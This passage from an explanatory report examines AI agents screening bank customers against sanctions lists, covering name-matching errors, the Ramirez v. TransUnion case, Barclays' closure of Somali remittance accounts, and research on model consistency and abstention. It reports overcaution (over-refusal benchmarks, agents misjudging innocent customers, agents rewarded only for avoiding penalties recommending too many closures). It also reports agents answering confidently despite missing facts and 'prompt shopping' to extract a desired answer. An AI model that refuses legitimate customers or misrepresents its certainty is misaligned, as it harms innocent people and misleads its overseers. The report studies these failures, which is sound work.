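Suppose a bank has 100,000 alerts, of which 100 concern listed people, and a model wrongly clears two of those. If staff recheck 1 percent of the cleared alerts, they have about a 2 percent chance of finding at least one of the two mistakes. To have a 95 percent chance, they would have to recheck about 78 percent. Even if the model had cleared all 100 listed people, a 1 percent sample would have about a 37 percent chance of missing every one of them (0.99 to the power of 100).

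Planting known cases gives a much better measure. The bank could invent 1,000 customers based on real list entries, give them realistic name variants, and run them through a test copy of its system. A model that misses 2 percent of listed people would wrongly clear about 20. If the model cleared none, the bank could be 95 percent confident that the miss rate on cases like these was below about 0.3 percent. The result would still depend on whether the invented variants resembled the names real customers use.

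People should still sample real alerts, because planted cases can contain only the problems that somebody thought of. They should concentrate on alerts that the model cleared on the name alone, especially when the dates match. It would also help if they decided for themselves before reading the model's explanation.

### A harder test on real alerts

The invented records in Huyut's test may have been easier than real ones. About 40 percent of the customers in its registered comparison were listed people. In *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time With Human-In-The-Loop Guidance*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) tested an agent on 11,846 real alerts from TikTok Pay, a payment service, of which only 156 (1.3 percent) were true matches.

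The agent used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Without guidance on the task, it missed 46 of the 156 matches and wrongly judged about a third of the innocent customers to be matches. The researchers then let the agent question the company's compliance staff when it was unsure and store their answers for later cases. With 1,000 questions, it missed 17 matches. With no limit, it asked 3,121 questions and still missed about nine, or 6 percent.

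Huyut's models did better than that, but the two results are hard to compare because the TikTok Pay agent used an older model, had no fixed written policy and worked with a watchlist that may have covered more than sanctions. The paper reports perfect scores for the human experts, presumably because their decisions served as the correct answers, so it can't show how often people make mistakes.

The AI saved a lot of time in both tests. The TikTok Pay experts took about 12 minutes per case, while the agent took less than half a minute even with unlimited questions. Huyut's models typically answered in 1.4 to 9.4 seconds. A-Team Insight reports that more than a quarter of British firms took three to five days to close name-screening alerts by hand. A bank could use some of the saved time to investigate uncertain cases properly.

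### What the test leaves open

Huyut's three models were of moderate size and ran with reasoning switched off, so they did not work through a problem at length before answering. Larger models or models that reason may do better. Huyut tried two more models in the pilot. Qwen3.8-27B missed 3.6 percent of 112 listed people but was not part of the full test. GLM-5.3's hidden reasoning used up the space allowed for the answer, and only 59 percent of its replies were readable, so Huyut dropped it. The test therefore does not fairly measure what reasoning would add.

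The models also judged each alert by itself and could not ask for a document or search for more information. A human reviewer can do both, and so could an AI agent with the right tools.

The test included no companies. Under a policy like this one, a different name is enough to clear an alert, but the name of a company such as Harbour Light Trading doesn't show who owns it. A bank that extended the policy to companies would need an ownership check before the model could clear an alert based on the name.

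## Harm from excessive caution: false matches and closed accounts

The innocent customers in Huyut's test were fictional, so a model's mistaken escalations harmed nobody. A real customer might wait a day for a payment, or lose the sale or the account, depending on whether somebody reviews the alert properly. For example, nobody reviewed an alert on Sergio Ramirez, a Californian, in February 2011.

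### A terrorist alert at a car dealer

After Ramirez chose a car at a Nissan dealership and agreed on the terms, the dealer ran a joint credit check on him and his wife. The report from TransUnion, one of the three largest US credit bureaus, carried an alert that his name matched a name in OFAC's database. The salesman told him that Nissan would not sell him the car because he was on "a terrorist list".

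The facts in the Ninth Circuit's *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (2020) show that the dealer already had everything it needed to clear the alert. The report named two listed men, Sergio Humberto Ramirez Aguirre, born in 1951, and Sergio Alberto Cedula Ramirez Rivera, born in the 1960s. It also gave the customer's birth year, 1976, and middle initial, L. Under the policy in Huyut's test, a reviewer would have cleared him at once because his date of birth conflicted with both entries. The salesman refused to check further but eventually agreed to sell the car to the customer's wife on her own credit.

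Ramirez called the Treasury, which referred him to TransUnion. Staff there told him repeatedly that his report had no alert. The copy he requested arrived without one, but TransUnion then sent a separate letter identifying him as a potential match, without explaining how to dispute this. He cancelled a family holiday abroad because he worried about what else the match might lead to. TransUnion removed the alert only after he consulted a lawyer and wrote to the company.

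An alert is supposed to start a review, but TransUnion sent this one to a salesman who treated it as a confirmed match. The dealer risked losing one sale by refusing, while selling a car to a listed person could have led to a penalty far larger than its profit. An AI agent that passes unresolved alerts to shops or landlords would create the same problem unless somebody there had the time and training to resolve them.

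### How TransUnion matched names

TransUnion had sold these alerts since 2002. An outside company, Accuity, compared each consumer's first and last names with OFAC's list and ignored dates of birth. TransUnion matched on names alone only for sanctions. For tax liens and bankruptcies, it required at least one other identifier, such as an address or a Social Security number.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible. TransUnion believed that the Act did not cover its sanctions alerts, because a contractor, Accuity, kept the sanctions data in a separate file. Sandra Cortez challenged that view in 2005, after a false alert delayed her car purchase for hours. In August 2010 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for her and held that a bureau could not escape its duty to disclose information by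 having a contractor store it. Courts would probably apply the same rule to a credit bureau that bought its matching from an AI supplier.

OFAC was also worried, and in October 2010 its officials wrote to TransUnion that a product without "rudimentary checks" could harm innocent consumers. TransUnion decided to call the alerts "potential" matches, though Ramirez's report three months later still listed a match. The company also began requiring first and last names to match exactly, which cut the false-positive rate from about 5 percent to about 0.5 percent.

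If the half-percent figure is the share of innocent people who get an alert, a bureau with files on 100 million people would wrongly flag 500,000 of them. TransUnion could not show that a single alert it had sold was correct. Its software also applied a loose standard for "identical" names, evidently disregarding the second surnames of both men on Ramirez's report.

### Who could sue

Ramirez sued in 2012 for himself and 8,184 others. The class covered only people who had asked for their own credit report between January and July 2011 and received the same confusing letter, so it left out everyone who had an alert but never asked for their report. TransUnion's records showed that during those seven months it had sent reports on 1,853 class members to potential lenders and none on the other 6,332.

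The jury awarded each class member $984.22 in statutory damages, which a court can grant without proof of financial loss, and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, for a total of about $60 million. The Ninth Circuit cut the punitive damages to four times the statutory damages, which reduced the total to about $40 million, but it held that the whole class could sue.

The Supreme Court reversed that ruling on June 25, 2021, by five votes to four. Under Article III of the Constitution, people can sue in federal court only if they have suffered concrete harm. Jones Day's *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions* (2021) explains that a risk of harm is not enough to sue for damages. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared the false alerts to defamation, which requires that someone other than the victim see the statement. The 1,853 people whose reports had gone to lenders could therefore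 sue over the inaccurate alerts, but the other 6,332 could not because their alerts had stayed in TransUnion's files.

Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, joined by the court's three liberals. He argued that Congress had given consumers a right to accurate reports and that TransUnion had violated it (Los Angeles Times, *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled as terrorists by credit agency*, 2021). Justice Elena Kagan added that the court had never before barred a specific group of plaintiffs whom Congress had allowed to sue (Barker, *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion*, 2021).

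The split between the two groups also depended on which months the records covered. The UC Berkeley Center for Consumer Law and Economic Justice (2021) and two other organisations argued in a brief supporting Ramirez that TransUnion had probably sent out every class member's report at least twice between February 2010 and December 2013. If so, many of the 6,332 had suffered the harm that the court required but could not prove it from seven months of records.

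TransUnion settled for $9 million. In *Ramirez v. Trans Union, LLC* (2022), the Northern District of California approved the settlement and expected each eligible person to receive more than $2,200. The 1,853 did not have to file a claim, but the other 6,332 people had to show that TransUnion had sent their alert to a third party. Of those, 305 filed claims and 147 succeeded. The court approved the payments in December 2022, almost 12 years after Ramirez tried to buy the car.

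### Unequal penalties for opposite errors

US law therefore treats a missed match and a false match very differently:

| | The firm deals with a blocked person | The firm refuses an innocent person |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can act** | OFAC | The person, if some law gives them a claim |
| **Proof of harm** | Not needed | Needed in federal court |
| **Effect of good faith** | Reduces the penalty | May defeat the claim |
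| **Example of the amount** | $2,500 to $377,700 as the base penalty for a $5,000 payment | About $2,200 in the Ramirez settlement |

The good-faith row reflects a provision of IEEPA, the statute behind most US sanctions. The provision protects firms from liability for what they do, or decline to do, in good faith reliance on the statute or its regulations. A bank can invoke it after freezing the account of a customer it honestly mistook for a listed person, but has no such defence to a civil penalty if it honestly mistook a listed person for someone else.

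Ramirez could also sue under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which regulates companies that sell reports about people to others. Most bank customers lack that advantage because the Act generally doesn't cover a bank that screens its own customer and acts on the result. Some people who can't sue in federal court may be able to sue in state court, where Article III doesn't apply, but they still need a law that gives them a claim.

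Private lawsuits could in principle make firms take false matches as seriously as missed ones. The jury's original $60 million award was more than OFAC collected from all its public cases in 2024. After the Supreme Court's ruling, a firm that wrongly flags thousands of people has much less reason to fear such an award, especially if it never shares the alerts outside the firm.

### What it costs to review false matches

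TransUnion's 0.5 percent appears to be the share of people the software wrongly flagged. Vendors of screening software usually quote the share of alerts that are false, often above 90 percent, though they have an interest in making the old software look bad. The two figures are easy to confuse. Suppose a bank screens 100,000 innocent customers and one listed person, and flags the listed person and 500 of the others. It has wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of its innocent customers, but 99.8 percent of its alerts are false.

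Independent evidence suggests that the vendors' figures are at least plausible. In the TikTok Pay test, the company's experts took about 12 minutes to review each alert, and so few alerts were true matches that they spent roughly 15 hours for every true match. At 12 minutes each, 100,000 such alerts a year would take 20,000 hours to review, or about 11 full-time reviewers.

Harm to customers is harder to measure than the hours firms spend on reviews, because firms do not bear it and have little reason to record it. Ramirez lost an afternoon and a holiday and was embarrassed, and none of this would appear in a bank's figures for the cost of reviewing alerts. A bank that replaced its reviewers with an AI agent could save most of the 20,000 hours but treat customers worse, if the agent refused people a reviewer would have cleared.

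### Common surnames

Name-only matching harms people with common names most. If 10,000 Americans share one listed man's name and ten share another's, software that compares only names will flag 10,000 innocent people for the first name and ten for the second.

Dates of birth remove most of this difference. If the 10,000 were born over 60 years, there are about 22,000 possible birth dates, so on average fewer than one person would share the listed man's exact date. A bank has to allow for some errors, since the strict date rule in Huyut's test missed about half the listed people. But accepting any date in the same year or the years on either side would still rule out all but about 500 namesakes.

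The UC Berkeley Center for Consumer Law and Economic Justice cited this clustering of surnames in a brief arguing that TransUnion's method hit Hispanic and Arab Americans hardest. In the 2010 census, 26 surnames covered a quarter of the Hispanic population, and 16.3 percent of Hispanic people had one of the ten most common. According to the brief, Hispanic surnames also dominated the SDN List, and nearly a quarter of the people on it came from Mexico, Venezuela or Colombia. Many innocent Hispanic people therefore shared surnames with people on the list.

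The argument is convincing for Hispanic names, though it is an inference from the census and the list, and the brief gives no count of alerts by ethnicity. The evidence is weaker for Arab Americans because the census did not ask about Arab ethnicity. The brief instead cites health researchers who use names to identify Arab patients. This suggests that the names are distinctive but does not show how many people share each one.

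The groups most at risk also change with US foreign policy, because new sanctions programmes add different kinds of names to the list. A bank should therefore use the current list to measure false matches by name origin, and repeat the measurement when it changes models.

A false alert can also harm some people more than others. The brief argues that it can frighten immigrants who are applying for permanent residence, because it implies that they are not allowed to do business in the United States. The brief's claims about health are weaker because they rest largely on psychological experiments in which reminders of a stereotype affected exam results or stress. Those results may not apply to a false alert at a car dealership, which is a very different setting.

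### One bank account for thousands of remittances

Somebody could have cleared the alert on Ramirez, but a bank can also drop a whole group of customers without assessing each one, a practice called de-risking. In May 2013 Barclays told about 250 corporate customers that it would close their accounts. About 80 of them were money-transfer companies, including Dahabshiil, which had banked with Barclays for 15 years and was the largest company sending money to Somalia.

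Somalia had no functioning commercial banks, so its emigrants used these companies to support their families. In 2012 they sent home at least $1.2 billion, compared with typical foreign aid of about $800 million a year, according to the Rift Valley Institute's *Challenges for the Somali money transfer sector*. A transfer from London worked roughly like this:

1. The sender gave an agent in London some cash and the recipient's details.
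2. An agent near the recipient in Somalia paid out the money, usually within hours.
3. The London agent pooled many customers' cash and paid it into the company's British bank account.
4. The bank sent the pooled money to a clearing house, usually in the United Arab Emirates.
5. The clearing house used it to pay for Somali traders' imports, and the traders reimbursed the agents in Somalia.

The system was cheap. Sending £120 from Britain to Somalia cost 5.65 percent, compared with 9.77 percent to Kenya. But the system needed a bank at the third and fourth steps. The bank handled large pooled sums without dealing with the senders or recipients, so it had to trust the company to keep money from al-Shabaab, the Somali militant group that the United States and others had sanctioned. It was much easier for the bank to close the company's account than to refuse one suspicious payment.

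### Why Barclays closed the accounts

Barclays cited money laundering and terrorist financing. In a statement quoted in FinTech Futures' *Barclays loses High Court battle on remittance closures*, the bank said that some money-transfer companies lacked the checks to spot criminal activity, and that if it were caught up in such payments it "could be punished by our regulators and potentially fined". It also mentioned the hundreds of millions that other global banks had paid. Barclays itself had paid $298 million in 2010 to settle American charges over payments involving Cuba, Iran and other sanctioned countries.

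The companies complained that Barclays never told them what they had done wrong. The Rift Valley Institute thinks this was probably because Barclays was weighing each customer's size and profitability against the risk and the cost of checking it, rather than responding to failures at particular companies. That cost had risen because the FCA had advised banks that quarterly audits of such customers were good practice. Only the larger companies brought in enough business to pay for these audits.

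The UK government's *Safer Corridors Rapid Assessment* (2013), which drew on the views of a former payments executive at the Royal Bank of Scotland, similarly concludes that the small fees banks earned on payments might no longer cover both the cost of their old computer systems and the risk of a large fine.

Sanctions, money-laundering rules and low profits all gave Barclays reasons to close accounts, and it is hard to separate their effects. Fear of Somalia alone can't explain the closures, because WorldRemit, an online company that also sent money there, kept its Barclays account. Barclays may have found WorldRemit's customers easier to trace because they did not bring cash to an agent. Small size can't be the whole explanation either, since Barclays gave notice to Dahabshiil, which had an estimated 40 to 60 percent of the Somali market.

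Money-transfer companies also often faced unproven internet claims linking them to terrorist groups. Compliance staff at a global US bank confirmed to the government study's researchers that such claims caused problems when taking on a customer, "whether true or not". An AI agent searching the news for bad publicity would find the same claims and could repeat them in every bank's file.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government accused al-Barakaat, then the largest Somali money-transfer company, of links to al-Qaeda. Many countries froze its accounts, and it went out of business. The Rift Valley Institute notes that nobody was ever able to substantiate the charges in law. Dahabshiil, another Somali money-transfer company, hired many of al-Barakaat's agents.

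### Two customers in court

Dahabshiil sued under competition law, arguing that Barclays dominated the British market for providing bank accounts to money-transfer companies and was abusing its position by leaving. On November 5, 2013, Mr Justice Henderson ordered Barclays to keep the account open until a trial. He found that the claim raised a serious question for trial but did not decide whether it was true, according to Brick Court Chambers' *International money remitter wins interim injunction against Barclays* (2013).

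He then compared what each side would lose while it waited. The companies had found no comparable bank and faced serious consequences without one. Barclays was unlikely to lose money by keeping them as customers, and they had promised to compensate it for any loss, according to Bristows' *High Court grants injunctions against Barclays in a non-FRAND competition case*.

The two sides settled before trial, and Dahabshiil agreed to move to other arrangements after a transition period, according to Retail Banker International's *Barclays UK agrees deal on Somali remittances*. The injunction gave Dahabshiil more time, but Barclays still ended the relationship.

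In 2015 the High Court compared the two sides' potential losses in another case against Barclays and this time ruled for the bank. A woman whose husband was under EU sanctions on Syria had asked the court to order Barclays to unfreeze her accounts. The judge could not be confident that the money would not reach her husband. JHA's *EU sanctions no injunctive relief for Syrian bank accounts* reports that the judge found the risk of Barclays committing a crime outweighed her difficulties.

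Dahabshiil could offer to cover any money Barclays lost by keeping its account open, but no customer can compensate a bank for a criminal conviction. This difference may explain why sanctions make banks especially cautious. It also means that a customer will find it much harder to get a court to keep an account open when the bank cites a specific sanctions risk.

### Where the money went

According to the Rift Valley Institute, legal transfers were continuing shortly after the November 2013 injunction, mainly because the companies had adapted, though nobody had yet evaluated the effects systematically. Campaigners had predicted disaster, and many people had expected the transfers to stop. Dahabshiil had warned that 41 percent of Somalis relied on remittances as their main income.

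Some of the adaptations made transfers more expensive or harder to supervise. British companies could send money through a larger company's bank account or use couriers to carry cash. In the United States, a small Minnesota bank that served most of the roughly 20 Somali-American companies decided in 2012 to close their accounts. Several of them then used distant banks that charged high fees, and hired armoured vehicles to take the cash there.

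Hammond (2015), in *The banks have closed a cash lifeline worth more than foreign aid*, put Somalia's remittances at up to $2 billion a year. The article's summary says the rules on money laundering and terrorism "severed vital remittance channels". Particular companies may have lost their channels even though money continued to reach Somalia through others. The continuing flow offers regulators little reassurance, because when a payment passes through two companies before it reaches a bank, the bank knows even less about who sent it.

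The four fully licensed Somali companies that had received notice also tried to persuade Barclays to reverse its decision. Their trade association promised to demand identification for every transfer, however small, and to bring in outside auditors, but Barclays did not change its mind. Better checks by a customer are of limited use to a bank that must still pay to verify them.

### De-risking beyond Somalia

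The US Treasury's *De-Risking Strategy* of April 2023 identified profitability as the main reason banks drop whole groups of customers. Profitability depends partly on the cost of complying with anti-money-laundering rules. The strategy also listed sanctions, reputation and unclear regulatory expectations among the causes. The most affected customers were small money-transfer companies, charities working in dangerous places and foreign banks that brought in little business.

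*Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (Eckert, Guinane and Hall, 2017) surveyed a random sample of American charities that work abroad and received 305 responses. About two-thirds had experienced some difficulty with banks. Delayed transfers were the most common problem, affecting 37 percent. Only 6 percent had lost an account, so a count of closed accounts would miss most of these difficulties. The survey relied on what the charities reported, and a charity often can't tell whether a transfer is late because of a sanctions alert, a money-laundering check or an ordinary mistake.

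Banks also de-risk each other. A correspondent bank makes payments in a country for a foreign bank that has no branch there, as in the payment from Ohio to Dubai. Using data from the payment network SWIFT, Rice, von Peter and Boar (2020) found in *On the Global Retreat of Correspondent Banks* that the number of active correspondents fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, although the value of payments grew. Banks withdrew more sharply from countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit money. This is consistent with banks avoiding risk, but such countries are often also poor, so low profits could explain some of the withdrawal.

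*Broken Relationships*, by Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, comes closer to showing that the lost links cause harm. They combined records of severed correspondent relationships in emerging Europe with data on individual exporters. When a local bank lost its correspondent banks, the firms that used it exported less, and higher domestic sales made up for only part of the loss. These firms had not necessarily done anything suspicious.

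### The banks' case for closing accounts

Banks can fairly defend closing accounts on commercial grounds. If a money-transfer company earns a bank £20,000 a year and one failure could cost tens of millions, keeping the account may not be worth the risk, even if the company is probably honest. The FCA (2025) fined Barclays £39,314,700, almost 2,000 times the yearly income in this example, for failings in how it handled money-laundering risk. The fine would have been £56 million without a discount for settling.

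The likelihood of the fine matters as much as its size. The fine is for poor checks, which a bank can improve without dropping the customer, though that also costs money. According to the UK government study, the heads of compliance at two of Australia's four largest banks recognised that closing accounts could hurt families in poorer countries, and said they faced a global regulatory risk they could not mitigate.

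Closing an account can therefore make sense for the bank and still do more harm than good overall, because the bank is penalized for missing a blocked person, while customers and their families bear the harm when it turns away honest business. A bank that counts only its own losses will close too many accounts, and an AI agent that a bank rewards only for avoiding penalties will recommend too many closures.

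The study suggested that a shared, independent body could screen senders and recipients, audit the companies and keep a record of people already found to be innocent namesakes. AI agents might now do much of that work at a price a small customer could afford. This would make checking cheaper, but banks would still fear fines because the proposal leaves them accountable for their own monitoring. The shared body would also need a way to cancel old clearances when the sanctions lists changed, or it would repeat Bank of America's mistake across many banks at once.

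### Account-closure rules and humanitarian exemptions

US policy has started to discourage account closures, though mainly for reasons other than sanctions. An August 2025 executive order told federal banking regulators to remove "reputation risk" from the guidance they use to supervise banks. The order targeted banks that refuse customers over their politics, religion or lawful business. It could help a money-transfer company that a bank rejects over unproven rumours, at least by removing the excuse that regulators care about bad publicity. It does not change strict liability under sanctions law, so a bank with real doubts about whether a blocked person is involved still has the same reason to refuse.

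Humanitarian exemptions deal with sanctions liability directly. In December 2022 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2664, which exempts payments and goods for humanitarian aid from its asset freezes. OFAC followed within two weeks by issuing general licences that cover aid groups' work under many of its sanctions programmes. Nobody has to apply for a general licence, so a bank can now process many payments for food or medical relief that would once have needed a specific licence.

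There is little evidence so far that the exemptions have made banks more willing to serve aid groups. The Treasury still counted charities among the worst affected in April 2023, but that was only four months after the exemptions. Even with an exemption, the bank must establish that the payment is for relief and falls within the licence. If profit is the main obstacle, as the Treasury found, legal permission alone will not persuade a bank to do that work for a small fee. An AI agent could make the work cheaper by comparing the charity's documents with the terms of the licence, but an agent loaded with only the SDN List, and not the licences, will keep stopping aid that the law allows.

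## How AI models handle unclear rules

An agent that has the humanitarian licences still has to interpret them, for example by deciding whether a generator for a clinic counts as medical relief. Researchers have tested how models behave when a rule is vague, when a fact is missing and when somebody wants the rule ignored. Most of their experiments use insurance policies, maths problems or office tasks, so the results apply only partly to sanctions.

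### One question in nine wordings

An agent that tells a bank a company is blocked should also say no when asked whether the bank may pay that company. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of consistency on 138 invented insurance disputes. In one, a driver's policy covers "car accessories", and a minor accident damages the navigation system in his car. The models had to say whether ordinary English speakers would consider him covered.

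Purushothama and colleagues asked each question in nine ways. They swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", asked whether the driver was *not* covered, and asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement that he was covered. With 15 models and 138 disputes, there were 2,070 sets of nine answers, and only nine of those sets were fully consistent.

That figure makes the models look worse than they were. One wording asks whether the model disagrees that somebody is not covered, which confuses people too. GPT-4 gave the same judgment under all nine wordings in only five disputes, but under at least seven of them in 125. Even without the four most troublesome wordings, however, the models were unanimous only about a third of the time.

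The models tested were old or small (GPT-4 and open models of up to 70 billion parameters), and the test recorded only the first word of each answer, so the models could not reason before answering. Current models would probably do better. The disputes were also about the everyday meaning of words, while OFAC defines terms such as "property interest" far more broadly than most people would.

A bank can run the same check on its own agent cheaply by asking each legal question in several wordings and escalating the case if the answers conflict. It should also log every attempt, because Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", in which somebody who wants a particular answer rephrases the question until the model gives it. A salesperson who wants a payment approved has a reason to do this.

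### When models disagree about a rule

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked five open models whether the replies in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each of 56 rules. The rules came from the published principles that Anthropic used to train its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, the models gave conflicting answers in more than half the conversations.

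They measured disagreement by entropy. If P(y) is the share of judges who give answer y, then

D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

D is 0 when all five judges agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two.

Luxi He and colleagues then tried two remedies that courts and agencies use. First, they told every model how to read the rule, for example narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. On the five most disputed rules, the models disagreed most, or nearly most, without such an instruction. Second, they rewrote the rule. They changed "Your response must discourage and oppose torture" (among other abuses) to "must not promote or condone" it, and average entropy, a measure of disagreement, fell from 0.265 to 0.027 across 12 ways of reading the rule. The new wording is clearer but requires less, since a reply that never mentions torture satisfies only the second version.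 Most of the seven people who compared the versions did not think the meaning had changed substantially.

A bank can't rewrite OFAC's rules, but it can use this method on its own policy before giving it to an agent. The danger is that agreement is easier to measure than correctness. A policy that blocks a company only if the register shows listed people holding half its shares would produce almost no disagreement, but it would have cleared the Kerimov money at IPI.

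The five models also tended to read rules broadly when a broad and a narrow reading gave opposite answers. If models read the British control test as broadly, they may be more likely to accept that Putin controls every Russian company than to follow Mr Justice Foxton's narrower view. Unless the bank's lawyers write their chosen reading into the instructions, the reading applied depends on which model the bank bought.

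### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

Ownership research often ends with a fact still missing, such as who holds 8 percent of Harbour Light. The agent should then say that it can't tell whether the company is blocked, which researchers call abstention.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. One question is how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't given. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24 percent less on average than the models they were built from. Giving one of them more time to think made it more accurate on questions that included all the necessary information, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were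 mixed.

The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working but then gave a definite answer. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured separately whether two open models noticed that information was missing and whether they then declined to answer. It also tested two remedies: an instruction to check for missing information first and a training method.

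| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| **Noticed that information was missing** | 45.3% | 52.9% |
| **Abstained** | 18.6% | 21.1% |
| **Abstained when told to check first** | 52.7% | 65.8% |
| **Abstained after training** | 88.5% | 72.4% |
| **Complete questions left unanswered after training** | 7.6% | 5.3% |

A bank should try the instruction before paying for training, because it costs almost nothing and the models still answered about 99 percent of complete questions when given it.

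The training method makes the model decide whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it, and stop if it decides the question isn't. The main reward gives 1 point for abstaining on an incomplete question and 0 for answering it. On a complete question, it gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for abstaining.

Suppose a model estimates the probability that information is missing at p, and would answer correctly if nothing were missing. Under these rewards, it can expect p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, for abstaining and 1 − p for answering, so abstaining has the higher expected reward only if p is above two-thirds. A bank that is strictly liable for paying a blocked company would want its agent to stop at a much lower probability, so it would have to change the rewards as well as the training questions.

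Signs that information is missing may also be available without any training. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes software that looks for these signs in a model's internal activity, then makes the model abstain or ask a question. A bank can use this method only with a model it runs itself, because the software needs access to the model's internals.

Models still differ greatly in how often they admit that they don't know an answer. In a 2026 competition on answering questions from supplied documents, Claude 4.5 Haiku admitted this on 79.4 percent of unanswerable questions and Qwen2.5-32B on 23.7 percent, according to *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026). Vague questions were harder than unanswerable ones for every model. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.78 on answerable questions but 0.34 on vague ones, because models tend to pick one plausible meaning and answer that. An instruction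 to "check the owner" is similarly vague, since "owner" could mean the registered shareholder, the person who supplied the money or the person who gives the orders.

### Measuring over-refusal

A model that abstains more will also refuse more requests it should have granted. Researchers usually measure this over-refusal with harmless requests that look dangerous. XSTest, from 2023, has 250 of them, including a question about how to "kill" a computer process, along with 200 unsafe requests for contrast. OR-Bench followed in 2024 with about 80,000 harmless requests. Both are mainly of historical interest now, but testing harmless and harmful requests together is still sound.

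*RefusalBench* (2026) shows why a test needs both legitimate requests and requests that a model should refuse. It tested 19 models on biology research prompts and added 15 prompts that any well-behaved model should refuse. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and all four from Anthropic, refused at least 95 percent of those 15. Another seven refused between 9 and 73 percent. If one of those seven seldom refuses legitimate research, that may be only because it seldom refuses anything.

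The TikTok Pay test gives a more relevant error rate for sanctions, because a match decision there normally stops somebody from opening an account. When the agent was allowed to ask the compliance staff 1,000 questions, it wrongly judged 20 percent of innocent customers to be matches. With unlimited questions, it still misjudged 12 percent. A newer model would presumably do better, but neither rate would be tolerable if nobody reviewed the decisions.

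A bank could measure over-refusal with pairs of cases that differ in one legally important fact:

| The agent should help | The agent should stop |
|---|---|
| Blocked people own 49 percent of the payee, and the bank has identified every other owner | Blocked people own 50 percent |
| A customer asks whether a payment to Iran would be legal | The customer tells the bank to send it |
| A charity's payment falls within a general licence | The same charity pays for something outside the licence |
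| An unlisted director signs for a company with a listed chairman | The chairman signs |

An agent that stops in both columns is reacting to words such as "Iran" and "listed" instead of applying the rule.

### How the TikTok Pay agent decided when to ask

Between answering and refusing, an agent can ask somebody. The TikTok Pay agent, called ARIA, handled each alert in four steps:

1. It judged whether the customer was the listed person and gave reasons.
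2. It answered a fixed set of questions about its own reasoning, such as what it had assumed and whether it knew the relevant rule.
3. It rated its confidence as high, moderate or low. Unless confidence was high, it asked a compliance expert for the answer, the rule or an explanation.
4. It stored the reply with a date and compared it with what it already had. If the new rule replaced an old one, it marked the old one as superseded and stopped using it. If the two conflicted, it could ask again.

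Choosing questions this way helped ARIA modestly. With 1,000 questions each, ARIA missed 17 true matches, a version that used a simple confidence score missed 20, and one that asked about random cases missed 22. With 100 questions, ARIA missed 26 matches when the experts could give fuller replies and 32 when they could say only "match" or "no match". Each of these differences is only a few customers, so another set of alerts might rank the methods differently.

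ARIA missed some matches even when it could ask unlimited questions, presumably because it was confident in a wrong answer and so didn't ask. A bank therefore can't rely on an agent's confidence alone to trigger review. It also needs fixed triggers, such as a trust in the ownership chain or a birth date that matches the sanctions list.

ARIA's memory would have prevented one of Bank of America's problems, old clearances that stayed in use after the facts had changed. But it can also give too little weight to old rules that are still in force. ARIA ranks stored rules by multiplying their scores for validity, relevance and recency, and the recency score shrinks exponentially with the time since somebody last confirmed the rule. If that score halved every year, OFAC's 2014 rule on adding stakes together would by now have 1/4,096 of its original weight, unless an expert had reconfirmed it. In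 the TikTok Pay test, removing the dates from the search did not change the number of missed matches. For sanctions, it would be safer to keep a rule at full weight until somebody repeals it.

### Agents that carry on without asking

ARIA's designers built it to ask questions, which other agents can do but mostly don't. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or blurred three to five necessary facts in each. One task was to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". The agent could question a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about the missing facts. The table shows how often an agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

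| Model | Database tasks, all facts given | Database tasks, had to ask | Programming tasks, all facts given | Programming tasks, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The test is deliberately severe, because an agent had to resolve every gap in a task to succeed. An agent that found each gap 80 percent of the time would find all four in a task only 41 percent of the time. Reading an ownership chart is sometimes just as strict, since one unresolved holding company can make the whole answer wrong. Most payments have no such gap, so these success rates are weak evidence of how well agents would handle routine screening.

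Agents also found most of the gaps only after they started work. Claude Opus 4.6 identified 61 percent of the missing facts in the database tasks when it could look at the database, but 11 percent from the instructions alone. A bank that lets an agent ask questions only at the start would lose most of the benefit of those questions, because the agent may have to read several filings before it discovers that a trust sits at the top of an ownership chain.

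Newer models still rarely ask questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for users who don't state all their requirements. On tasks that involved finding information, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0 percent) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8 percent) asked a question in more than 5 percent of cases. Many of the questions were also poor. Of the 609 questions the models asked altogether, 24 percent were about something the user had left out and 53 percent were about something the user had already said.

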